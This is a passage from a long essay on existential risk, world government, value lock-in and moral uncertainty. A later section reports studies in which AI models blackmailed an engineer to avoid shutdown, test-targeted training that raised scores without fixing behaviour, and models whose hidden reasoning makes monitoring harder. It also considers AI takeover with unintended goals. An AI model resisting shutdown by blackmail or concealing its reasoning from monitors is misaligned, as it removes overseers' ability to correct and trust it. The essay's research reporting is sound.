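Founding rules have lasted even less time. Only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to the Cline Center's *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a summary of the book by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton. The University of Illinois (2007) described an early stage of the project, which covered some 760 constitutions used since the American one took effect. The average lifespan was then 16 years, with about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. These figures are weak evidence about danger to life, because countries usually survive the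 replacement of a constitution. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, a working paper by the same researchers, adds that there are sometimes very good reasons to replace one.

A blogger's *Book Review* (2009) lists three features that the reviewed book links to constitutions lasting decades longer: many groups take part in the drafting, the text is easy to amend or reinterpret, and it is specific and covers a lot. The American constitution lacks all three, and the researchers consider it an odd exception. Tim Lenton, one of Scheffer's co-authors, similarly observed that some societies got through their crises and lasted much longer, but had to reinvent themselves to do it. If a singleton were anything like these examples, making it unable to change might shorten its life.

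But a singleton might differ from the states in the data, which all had neighbours and were all run by human beings. Losing its neighbours could make a state safer, because nobody would be left to conquer it, or it could speed up the decay that Hanson fears. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* illustrates both effects with a computer simulation of Old World history, in which neighbours annex about 70% of the states and the other 30% collapse from within. The largest empires have few rivals able to invade them, but they don't last correspondingly longer, because they all eventually collapse from within. This result is largely built into the simulation, because all its farming states tend towards crisis as their populations grow and elite positions run out. A government run by machines might not have this tendency, and might fail in unprecedented ways.

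### Natural disasters

Ord estimates natural risk at one in 10,000 per century, which gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving it for 100 centuries. A risk that small can be ignored for a long time, but at that rate humanity would last a million years on average, and its chance of lasting a billion years would be practically zero. A future that long would require natural risk to fall as well.

A singleton could reduce some of the risk. Asteroids are the best example, because the technology for deflecting them may be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves. Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that people would probably also use the technology for mining or war, so they might be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it. Carl Sagan thought this danger came from the lack of global institutions that countries could trust. Jebari and Adler argue that a deflection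 system run by such institutions could make everyone safer.

Other natural threats would be beyond any government's control. The blog post *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (Technically Exists, 2018) objects to Bostrom's definition of a singleton as able to prevent any threat to its existence, since nothing could survive the end of the universe. Its other examples include vacuum decay, in which empty space would change into a more stable state and the change would spread at the speed of light. These threats hardly matter over thousands of years, but they mean that no singleton could guarantee survival forever.

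### Is there good reason to expect the danger to end?

Thorstad thinks the evidence for a time of perils is weak. Pessimists believe the risk is high now because people have invented such destructive technology. Future technology will probably be much more powerful, so by the same reasoning, the risk should keep rising unless something intervenes. He examines several things that might do so and finds each inadequate.

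Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who will grow up and acquire virtues such as patience and prudence. Thorstad replies that they say little about why this should happen or how it would make the risk fall so far. A government could become more patient, for example, by giving more weight to future generations, as some already do, but voters would probably reject one much more patient than they are.

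Wealth might make people spend more on safety. However, the early model that Thorstad examined treats consumption as the source of risk, and most pessimists are more afraid of new technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens. He also doesn't expect space settlement to help much in the next few centuries. A Mars colony would protect humanity from an asteroid, but a superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could probably defeat a small colony too. Settlements light years apart would be safer, but building them would take many millennia.

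Jebari and Adler wrote their paper largely to answer Thorstad. They agree that people who believe in a time of perils have seldom argued for it properly, and they offer world governance as the missing cause. They think Thorstad's twentyfold limit on what global unity could add leaves out the main benefit, a change in how states behave towards one another. Competition makes great powers reckless, as when the Soviet Union built a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Countries also hoarded protective equipment and held back important data during the COVID-19 pandemic. Doing the same in a pandemic that threatened extinction would be disastrous.

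This is a better answer than an appeal to wisdom, because it identifies specific dangers and explains how they would shrink. But Jebari and Adler don't estimate how much the total risk would fall, and their argument that it would stay low is weak. They mostly cite theorists who expect their own preferred system to be stable, and nobody has been able to test these predictions. Wendt thinks only a world state could satisfy everyone's desire for recognition, and Francis Fukuyama thinks liberal democracy has already won the contest between ideologies. The political scientist Daniel Deudney expects joint control of nuclear weapons to be stable, at least while Earth is the only power in space.

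Jebari and Adler claim only that the centuries, and perhaps millennia, after the time of perils are likely to be survivable. They concede that their argument may not support survival for a billion years. In Thorstad's Simple Model, removing all risk for N centuries is worth exactly N centuries of human life, so thirty safe centuries would be a wonderful achievement but would not give the future astronomical value.

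Their argument also supports ending the rivalry between great powers more than it supports creating a singleton. In Deudney's version, several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the weapons, so that none of them could dominate. If that worked, the world could have much of a singleton's safety with less danger of a bad ruler.

### One hundred centuries with a singleton

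To see how these dangers combine, suppose that without a singleton humanity faces a 2% risk of extinction from its own actions each century, plus Ord's natural risk. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is then 13%. Now suppose a singleton removes 95% of the man-made risk. Creating it carries a one-off 5% risk of extinction, and afterwards it has a 1% chance each century of failing in a way that kills everyone.

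| Source of risk | Size | Chance of surviving it for 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the singleton | 5%, once | 95% |
| Man-made dangers it fails to prevent | 0.1% per century | 90% |
| Failures of the singleton itself | 1% per century | 37% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% per century | 99% |
| All of them together | | 31% |

The singleton more than doubles humanity's chance of lasting that long, but its own failures now account for most of the danger. Eliminating the remaining man-made risk would raise the chance of survival only from 31% to 34%, while halving the risk of internal failure would raise it to 52%.

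The risk of creating the singleton matters most at the start. Humanity would be worse off with the singleton for the first five centuries and better off from the sixth. Over 100 centuries, the outcome depends mainly on whether the singleton's own failures are less likely than the disasters it prevents. In this example, the singleton stops being worthwhile if its internal risk exceeds about 1.85% per century. If the original danger were Ord's one in six, a singleton could be far less reliable than this and still improve the odds.

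No one knows the real internal risk. A reader of Overcoming Bias once imagined a world government as likely to destroy itself each year as an average person is to commit suicide, or about 13 in 100,000. Such a government would have a 98.7% chance of lasting a century but only a 26% chance of lasting 100 centuries. Another reader objected that governments don't change their minds as suddenly as people do, because a shift in public mood has to last through several years of elections before it can change control of a legislature. As another rough guide, if a singleton fell as often as Ciliberti's empires did, and one fall in thirty killed everyone, the risk would be close to the 1% in the table.

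The example also makes the harsh assumption that every serious failure is fatal. If a failed singleton instead broke up into rival states, and the risk went back to 2% per century, humanity's chance of lasting 100 centuries would be about 52%. But the table counts only extinction, so a singleton that became a permanent tyranny would count as a success.

With the risks in the table, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is about one in 73,000. A singleton meant to last that long would have to keep getting more reliable.

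## Could a value system be held in place indefinitely?

A government's values can change while it stays in power. After Stalin died, the Soviet Union kept its ruling party and its official ideology for almost four decades, but his successors killed far fewer of their own citizens and freed most of the slave labourers. To lock in its values, a singleton would therefore have to stay in power and also remove whatever causes governments to change their values.

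### Why past regimes changed

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman group the causes of past instability under four headings and suggest how each might disappear.

| Cause of change | Example | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | Spanish conquistadors and their local allies overthrew the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government, which would leave no foreigners to intervene |
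| Ageing and death | Stalin's and Mao's successors abandoned much of what they had stood for | Much longer human lives, or AI systems that don't age |
| New technology | Farming favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Technological maturity, or one group so far ahead that no invention could let a rival catch up |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup, or choose not to stop it | Armies and police forces made up of loyal machines |

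Foreign pressure can also force a country to change without conquest. Japan had almost given up guns during its long isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

The researchers use the list to argue that the short duration of past states is weak evidence about future institutions, which might not face the same causes of change. They don't claim the list is complete.

### Succession and the totalitarian threat

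In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to fail or whether the world was lucky. These regimes used terror to try to remake human behaviour, and they killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. None of the main ones stayed totalitarian for very long. Caplan thinks the deaths of leaders did the most to change the Soviet Union and China.

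Nazi rule in Germany ended mostly because of luck. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Caplan sees every reason to think that a more cautious Hitler would have ruled for life, as Stalin and Mao did.

Totalitarian rule weakened in the Soviet Union and China after Stalin and Mao died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, kept the basic structure of the state but let some of Stalin's victims back into the Party and allowed Alexander Solzhenitsyn to publish. This demoralised loyal communists, because the Party itself now called Stalin a tyrant. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him and stopped public discussion of the Party's "mistakes", but they didn't bring back mass murder. As they aged, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to lead the country. In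 1985 they chose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was 54, and his moderate reforms got out of control. China changed faster, and within a few years of Mao's death in 1976 Deng Xiaoping had in effect returned farming to private hands and begun to move towards a market economy. The country was still a dictatorship, but Caplan no longer counts it as totalitarian.

Caplan concludes that the Soviet Union and China could have kept their old policies, but that their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth for them. Against the popular explanation that communism didn't work, he points out that Stalin and Mao were most secure when millions of their people were starving, and that the reforms began when conditions were comparatively good. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners for the top job, and Mao could have had Deng killed. In *A Hard Act to Follow* (2023), Joseph Torigian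 disputes the conventional history of these power struggles but agrees that they brought more reform-minded leaders to power.

Two countries are not much evidence, as Caplan admits. Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in some other way first. This suggests that regimes so secure that only death could remove the leader are unusual, but it doesn't contradict Caplan, whose argument is about those regimes.

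Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime would be more secure if it ruled the whole world. With no rivals to tempt its future leaders or overtake it, it could stagnate safely. It might prefer stagnation, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". The arrangement in George Orwell's *1984*, where three totalitarian states divide the world, would be nearly as stable, provided none of them liberalised and made the others look bad.

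He is less worried about surveillance than about "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", which he called the great technological danger in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*. The later Soviet Union kept its people frightened by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and better cameras would not have exposed the real danger to the regime, which was secret doubters inside the Party. Brain scans or genetic tests for independent-minded personalities might expose them, and drugs that kept leaders alive would make successions rare.

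Caplan then estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He calls his estimates guesswork and gives them mainly so that others can disagree clearly.

| What Caplan assumes | His probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
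| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of countries doesn't fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan thinks political unification affects the risk far more than any technology does. But these estimates fit poorly with the rest of the chapter. If unification brings a 25% risk and the overall risk is only 5%, the chance of unification can't be more than 20%. Yet he also writes that world government "seems likely to gradually emerge" over a few centuries. If that means a better than even chance, the overall risk should be at least 12.5%. The estimates might still be consistent if he was imagining a world government that left its members nominally independent, as the EU does.

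Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once people had nowhere else to go. He also doubted that a country with a breakthrough in AI could keep its monopoly long enough to subdue the others. MacAskill, writing for Forethought seventeen years later, disagrees on this last point because he expects AI to speed up its own development so much that even a small lead could soon become decisive.

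Caplan warns that fear of some other catastrophe could lead people to create a singleton, such as a world government, that later became totalitarian. That government might then be bad at noticing further catastrophes, because frightened officials don't report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But totalitarian states have been very good at tasks that need only brute force and resources. Caplan also accepts that a small risk of tyranny would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without drastic action.

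### How AGI could preserve values

Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could keep a value system in place for far longer than the Politburo managed to. They consider whether this would be feasible if someone wanted it, and mostly leave aside how likely anyone is to try.

A value system needs a detailed record to last, and writing preserves too little. Nobody can work out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology, because they didn't record enough of their views. If engineers learn to run a copy of a human brain as software, an institution could store copies of its founders and consult them. Otherwise, an AI system could discuss difficult cases with the founders at length until it could predict their answers. The preserved values could be complex, such as a religion, a commitment to democracy, or whatever one particular group of people would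 have wanted.

The record must then last. Computers store data as discrete symbols, usually ones and zeros, so a damaged copy can be restored exactly. Suppose each copy of a single bit has an independent chance p of being wrong by the end of the year. If an institution keeps three copies and trusts the majority, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

An institution could store several copies of each bit of data and read the bit by majority vote. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, the chance that the majority is wrong after a year is about one in 3,400 with three copies and about one in 100,000 with five. If the institution repairs damaged copies every year, eleven copies would keep the total risk to a bit below 0.05% over a million years. The error rate falls exponentially as copies are added, so protecting data for much longer takes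 only a few more copies. Existing error-correcting codes give the same protection with less storage, and similar methods can protect calculations as well as data.

All of this depends on the errors being independent, and a meteorite that hit the computer would damage every copy stored there at once. Keeping copies in many distant places, like the separately stored hard drives in Eubanks's example, solves this problem. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then destroy them all.

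To act on a perfect record, the institution would need AI systems that reliably pursued its goals. Building such systems is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has solved it, but they think a lock-in would require only a fairly easy version. The systems would not need to be more capable than humans, and they could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could forbid competitors. Their values would not have to match the founders' exactly, since a ruler might prefer one slightly imperfect handover to a machine over a long series of imperfect handovers to human heirs.

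Even a loyal system has to keep learning about the world, and learning might change its values. The proposed safeguard is to leave the original system untouched and start fresh copies of it whenever an important or unclear decision arises. These copies would learn only what they needed to judge the case, and several could receive the evidence in different orders and compare conclusions. They would oversee the systems that did the daily work. MacAskill likens this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they had meant.

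Finally, the institution must defend itself. The researchers assume that it has uncontested military and economic power. Its loyal AI systems could greatly outnumber everyone else, and it would not depend on anyone who might go on strike or join a coup. A large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption could block sunlight for years, but machines with another source of energy would survive. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power, or escaping into space to do either. It might not need to censor anyone, since the opinions of people who couldn't threaten it would hardly matter. The researchers' main doubt is about hacking, because centralised power might make a single security flaw a worldwide problem.

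### How long it might last

Finnveden and colleagues are "especially confident" that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that one could remain stable for a trillion years, leaving aside encounters with aliens. More cautiously, they say there is at least a 20% chance that trillion-year stability is feasible. They consider the arguments about storage and defence solid but those about keeping AI loyal somewhat weaker, because they can't rule out every source of drift.

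Aliens are the most important exception, since even a civilisation that controlled everything around it could meet a stronger one. The models the researchers cite suggest this is probably billions of years away. The institution would also end when it ran out of usable energy, or if some unforeseen event affected the whole universe.

The high confidence that a civilisation could remain stable for millions of years rests on the possibility that it could stagnate completely, with no new technology or ideas to unsettle it. But permanent stagnation is one of Bostrom's four kinds of existential catastrophe, so the form of lock-in that seems easiest to achieve is one to avoid under maxipok. To last for billions of years, a civilisation would have to leave Earth before the sun made it uninhabitable, so it would need to keep learning for at least a while.

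The researchers also give a reason to expect some kind of lock-in eventually. If there is a fixed chance each year of entering a state that nobody ever leaves, the world will enter one sooner or later, just as a species facing a constant risk of extinction will eventually die out. The conclusion fails if the yearly chance falls fast enough, but they point out that if lock-in became permanently unlikely, something about the world would already have stabilised.

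### Other ways for values to persist

MacAskill adds several mechanisms for lock-in that don't require a world constitution, some of which don't require a singleton either. He first argues that lock-in is possible even though history has always been turbulent, because a roulette wheel is also turbulent and the ball still ends up in one slot.

Very long lives would be enough to keep a value system in place indefinitely in some cases. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer in the 1950s and made copies. Every member of the Politburo, every police officer and every soldier could then have been a copy of Stalin. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a weaker effect, since an immortal dictator could still change his mind or lose a power struggle. But it would give rulers a selfish reason to protect their position for much longer.

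People who do die might design their successors. Parents and teachers have never been able to pass on their values reliably, and this has been one of the main sources of change. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will be able to choose what those minds want. A dictator who could do this would not need secret police, because the citizens would sincerely approve of the regime. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them. If morality works the same way, then even in a free society, a generation that designed its children to share its moral views could end moral progress while meaning well.

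Individuals might also fix their own values. With sufficiently advanced technology, a religious believer could choose to be certain of their faith, so that no evidence could ever make them doubt it. A party member might choose unshakeable loyalty. Social pressure could spread the practice beyond fanatics if people began to look suspicious for refusing to make themselves permanently incapable of holding some hated opinion. A preference can even be self-sustaining, since someone who wants to obey a certain teacher, and wants to keep wanting to, has no motive to undo the change.

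Space settlement could preserve values through property. If star systems are easy to defend, how people first divide them up matters a great deal. A "finders keepers" rule would favour whoever was most powerful at the time, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The division might come soon after AGI. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small probes at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

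He expects the variance in the value of the future, or how widely the possible outcomes are spread, to fall by about a third this century. He thinks most of that fall would come from events other than human extinction or AI takeover. He gives no calculation for this estimate, and much of it depends on his view that AGI is likely within decades and would lead to explosive technological progress.

### Drift

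Values may be harder to preserve than data. A goal has to refer to things in the world, and new knowledge can change how people or machines classify those things. Suppose a constitution guarantees one vote to every person, but its drafters never considered that a person might be copied. A guardian that has stored every word perfectly must still decide whether a thousand copies get a thousand votes. It could follow the drafters' reasoning to either answer, and it isn't obvious which would count as drift.

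Finnveden and colleagues suggest testing a new interpretation on fresh copies of the original system. If the copies reject it after hearing a fair summary, or reach different verdicts depending on the order in which they hear the arguments, something has probably gone wrong. An institution could then avoid the arguments that caused the problem. At the extreme, it could forbid philosophy and halt technological change to prevent unfamiliar cases from arising.

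Shutting out arguments that might change a society's values would work, but it limits which values can last, because a society that cared about being right would want to hear those arguments. The researchers acknowledge that all such philosophically ambitious institutions might arrive at similar values, perhaps because there are moral truths to discover. Their claim that a wide variety of values could be locked in would then apply only to institutions that refused to think about certain things. Those institutions might also be worse at surviving, since their refusal to learn may cause them to miss a new danger.

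A value system could also be lost by chance. Each decision may carry only a tiny risk of starting an irreversible change, but there would be a great many decisions. Even a yearly risk of one in a million leaves only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The proposed solution is again a majority vote, this time among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds. Voting corrects mistakes that the systems make independently, but not mistakes caused by a blind spot they all share, and copies of one mind will share most of their blind spots. Adding more copies does not help in a situation that misleads all of them.

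### Can developers instil values precisely enough?

The lock-in argument also depends on developers first giving the system the intended values, which they now have considerable experience trying to do.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined fictional scenarios in which an AI system could achieve a goal by acting unethically, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant refusing to act unethically in similar scenarios reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

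But the team didn't regard this as a real solution. Training on scenarios so similar to the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Training the model to give thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas worked better. It achieved the same test results with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model did better in a broader assessment. In another experiment, the team trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

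These results are encouraging about teaching principles, but they also show that a model's values can shape its behavior inconsistently. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. A later model, Sonnet 4.5, almost never blackmailed anyone after training on similar scenarios, but it still misbehaved far more often than its successors in unfamiliar situations.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give more reason for hope in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI systems design training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods worked on a test that the systems hadn't trained for and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. But people already knew how to measure all ten problems, and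 a guardian of values would also have to behave well in situations that nobody had thought to test.

Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside AI models, wrote in his December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reports that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also fears that models are becoming harder to monitor from the outside. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. This is a problem for a lasting lock-in, which would rely on machines checking one another's loyalty. Lindsey's team is working on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

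Even 1% is high for a lock-in. A guardian that faced one serious temptation a year, with a 1% chance of giving in each time, would have only a 37% chance of staying loyal for a century. The comparison is unfair to a dominant institution, which could have many systems watching one another and could spend centuries on the problem, while today's companies are in a hurry. But the institution would first have to become dominant, and Finnveden and colleagues warn that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, they may not get another chance. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about future ones.

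Poor alignment would not necessarily prevent lock-in either. If AI systems took over with goals that nobody had intended, those goals might last as long as the intended ones would have. Only systems whose values kept changing would prevent lock-in, and those values might not change in a way that anyone would welcome.

### Could opinion narrow by accident?

So far, someone has always chosen to preserve or transmit certain values, even if they didn't foresee the result. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether chatbots could narrow people's opinions without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and developers then train new chatbots on what those people write. Both people and chatbots may treat their own opinions, repeated back to them, as independent confirmation.

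Their mathematical model has one AI system and a number of users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Every user keeps making new measurements, which are accurate on average but noisy. The AI system combines the users' beliefs and reports the result to all of them, and they update on it as if it were fresh evidence. Let M be the number of users, a the weight that the AI system gives to each user's belief, and b the weight that each user gives to the AI system's, where a weight of 1 means full trust. Everything depends on the product

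M × a × b

Each time confidence travels from the users to the AI system and back, it is multiplied by the product of the number of users and the two trust weights. If this product is less than 1, the recirculated confidence fades and the evidence leads everyone to the truth. If it is more than 1, that confidence grows exponentially while real evidence accumulates only at a steady rate, so the group becomes ever more certain of a false answer set by chance errors in the early measurements. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so even low trust can be enough. Millions of users don't necessarily make lock-in certain, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger.

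The researchers also ran a simulation with 100 artificial users, each played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The users started with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for the young. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had no knowledge of its own and simply summarised what the users believed. On all four topics, the users' opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one topic, opinions that had been balanced around the middle ended up at about 0.9. But the researchers had told the users how much to trust the authority, and the users received no new facts that could correct them. The simulation therefore shows that such a lock-in can happen, but not how likely it is.

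For evidence about real people, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They removed the many near-identical messages that seemed to come from automated use, extracted the concepts that users mentioned, and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

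Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model, since most other influences on users would change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches for which they had data. Other measures mostly agreed, although the results for one switch were mixed. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after new versions, but only two results were statistically significant.

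Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't yet know why the drops occurred. A new version might attract different uses, for example, and people can ask a chatbot about fewer topics without changing what they believe. The researchers suggest randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run. A year of conversations also can't show whether a loss of diversity would last for decades, let alone millions of years.

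## What might be lost by freezing present-day values?

A generation that fixed its values permanently would decide for everyone after it. In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784), Kant argued that no generation has the right to do this. His example was an assembly of clergymen who swear an oath to an unalterable creed so that they can supervise the people's beliefs for all time. Kant called such a contract "absolutely null and void", even if parliaments and peace treaties had confirmed it.

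Kant defined enlightenment as learning to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and he thought humanity was destined to progress in this way. He therefore argued that an age would commit a crime against human nature if it prevented the next from adding to its knowledge and correcting its errors. His test for a law was whether a people could impose it on itself, and he thought no people could give up enlightenment on behalf of its descendants. A monarch couldn't do it for them either, because a monarch's authority comes from the people's collective will.

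Kant did allow a people to adopt a religious order for a short, fixed period, provided that everyone remained free to criticise it in print. But he thought even one lifetime was too long to forbid public questioning. He did not object to strong government as such. He admired Frederick the Great of Prussia, who let people argue as much as they liked as long as they obeyed, and he thought a ruler with a large, disciplined army could allow more free discussion than a republic would dare. A singleton might therefore satisfy Kant if it left people free to argue and eventually to change its rules.

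Kant held that later generations could ignore an illegitimate contract. That remedy works against an oath, which people can break, but it would be little use against a constitution that machines reliably enforce. Kant also assumed that a free public would become more enlightened, and he didn't estimate how much a frozen society would lose. The loss depends first on how likely present values are to contain a serious mistake.

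### Why present values are probably wrong somewhere

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that modern Western societies are probably committing a moral catastrophe without knowing it. He means wrongdoing about as serious as killing or enslaving people, with something like a million victims a year, for which many members of society share responsibility.

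Williams argues partly from history. Nearly every society he can think of persecuted people for their race, sex or religion, fought needless wars, or routinely tortured prisoners, and he suspects that many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they still kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks we are in the same position, aware of our progress but unable to see how much further we have to go. He adds that the first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, whereas his own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted.

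A freeze at almost any earlier date would have preserved slavery, and the United States came close to trying one in 1861, when Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of keeping the slave states from seceding. If the states had ratified it, the amendment would have barred the federal government from abolishing slavery and ruled out any later amendment on the subject. Williams thinks that even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might turn out to be wrong, and that a disastrous war was better than making the policy irrevocable. But the Civil War didn't threaten humanity with extinction, so someone could agree with him about 1861 and still accept a lock-in that prevented extinction.

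Williams's other argument doesn't depend on history. There are many separate ways for a society to go wrong. It could be mistaken about who matters morally, how harshly to punish crime, how much it owes to poor people abroad, or what it owes to future generations. Even if it is probably right about each of these, it is much less likely to be right about all of them. Suppose there are ten independent questions, and a society has a 90% chance of answering each one correctly. Its chance of making no mistakes is

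0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so there is a 65% chance that it has got at least one answer wrong. Williams's own example has 15 questions, with 95% confidence in each, and gives a 46% chance of no mistakes.

| Chance of being right about each question | No mistakes in 10 questions | No mistakes in 15 | No mistakes in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 21% | 4% |
| 95% | 60% | 46% | 21% |
| 99% | 90% | 86% | 74% |

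These figures depend heavily on the questions being independent. If all ten answers came from the same upbringing and were either all right or all wrong, the chance of no mistakes would be 90%. If the ten possible mistakes excluded one another, their probabilities would add up to 100%, and the society would certainly have made one of them. Williams points out that some mistakes do exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and punishing them too leniently. He thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would have far more than 15 items. But nobody knows how to measure the probabilities, and someone who was 99% sure of each answer could feel fairly safe after reading the table.

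### Animals, digital minds and population size

If Williams is right, the mistake may well be about something people already argue over, such as factory farming. Factory farms didn't exist in 1900, but by 2025 they were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). This isn't a catastrophe if animals have no moral standing, but Williams shows that it could be one even if they matter far less than humans. Americans kill about 100 million pigs a year. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a human, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, that is as bad as killing a million people.

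Digital minds, meaning AI systems or simulated brains that have experiences or interests of their own, raise a similar question about beings that may not exist yet. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two opposite mistakes. If people own digital minds and treat them like any other software, a vast number of beings might live much worse lives than they could have, and switching one off might amount to killing it. But if people give digital minds full voting rights, their fast-growing populations could soon outvote humans, which would be a disaster if human values are especially valuable.

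Population ethics compares populations of different sizes. Suppose one possible world has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each, and another has a trillion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the second world is twice as good. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive level, and subtracts value if it is below. If that level is 5, the first world is worth 950 billion and the second is worth minus 3 trillion, which is worse than an empty world. A civilisation that locked in either view could create a world that is catastrophic on the other.

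Freezing current values would settle some of these questions, because current laws and habits already imply answers to them. A society that kept treating animals and software as property would be betting that neither has much of a claim to better treatment. It may have no neutral alternative. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some environmentalists would want humanity to leave most of space untouched, while people who value flourishing lives would see that as an enormous waste.

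### How one mistake could spoil a good future

Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" more broadly than Williams, for any very large loss of value, whether or not anyone is to blame. They suggest that the value of a future might be the product of several factors, each scored between 0 and 1, so that a low score on any one factor would make the total low. A world of happy, free people could fall far short of the ideal if they were all identical, and so could a world of happy, diverse people who had no freedom.

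Suppose a society locks in values that earn it 0.9 for happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of animals, but only 0.1 for the treatment of digital minds. Its average score is a respectable 0.74, but the product is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.07

If people could later raise the last score to 0.9, the future would be worth 0.59, or nine times as much. If its value were the average of the scores instead, the same correction would raise it only from 0.74 to 0.9. Minor flaws also compound when the factors are multiplied, so a future that scores 0.9 on each of ten factors has a value of only 0.35.

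To illustrate how rare very good futures might be, Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each score independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and even a future better than 99.9% of others is worth only about 0.48.

They call this a toy model, and its results depend mostly on its assumptions. It assumes that scores near zero are as likely as scores near one, as if nobody were trying to make the future good. It also assumes that the scores are independent, although a society wise enough to treat animals well might also treat digital minds well. If all five scores were always equal, the expected value would be 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be worth more than half of the maximum, compared with fewer than 0.1% when the scores are independent. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no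 score can be negative.

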